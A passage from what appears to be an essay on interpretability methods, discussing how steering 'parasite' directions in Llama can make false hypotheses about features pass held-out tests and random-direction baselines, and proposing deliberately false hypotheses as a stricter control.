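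New inputs need to differ from the training inputs in the right way. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the classification depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, and made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The new words didn't expose the parasite because Llama represents the difference between food and entertainment for those words as well. The false hypothesis about sentiment therefore passed a test on separate examples. Wu and colleagues are still right to demand such a test, since it rules out a direction that works for only one pair of facts.

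Feature interventions are usually compared with interventions along random directions. This helps rule out effects that come only from pushing the model very hard, but it is a weak check for parasites, because a parasite contains a direction that does steer the output, and a random direction almost never will. Testing a deliberately false hypothesis, such as that the subject's gender controls the verb, is a stricter comparison. If the same search over features, layers and strengths also finds an intervention that makes gender control the verb, then finding one that fits a plausible hypothesis is poor evidence for that hypothesis.
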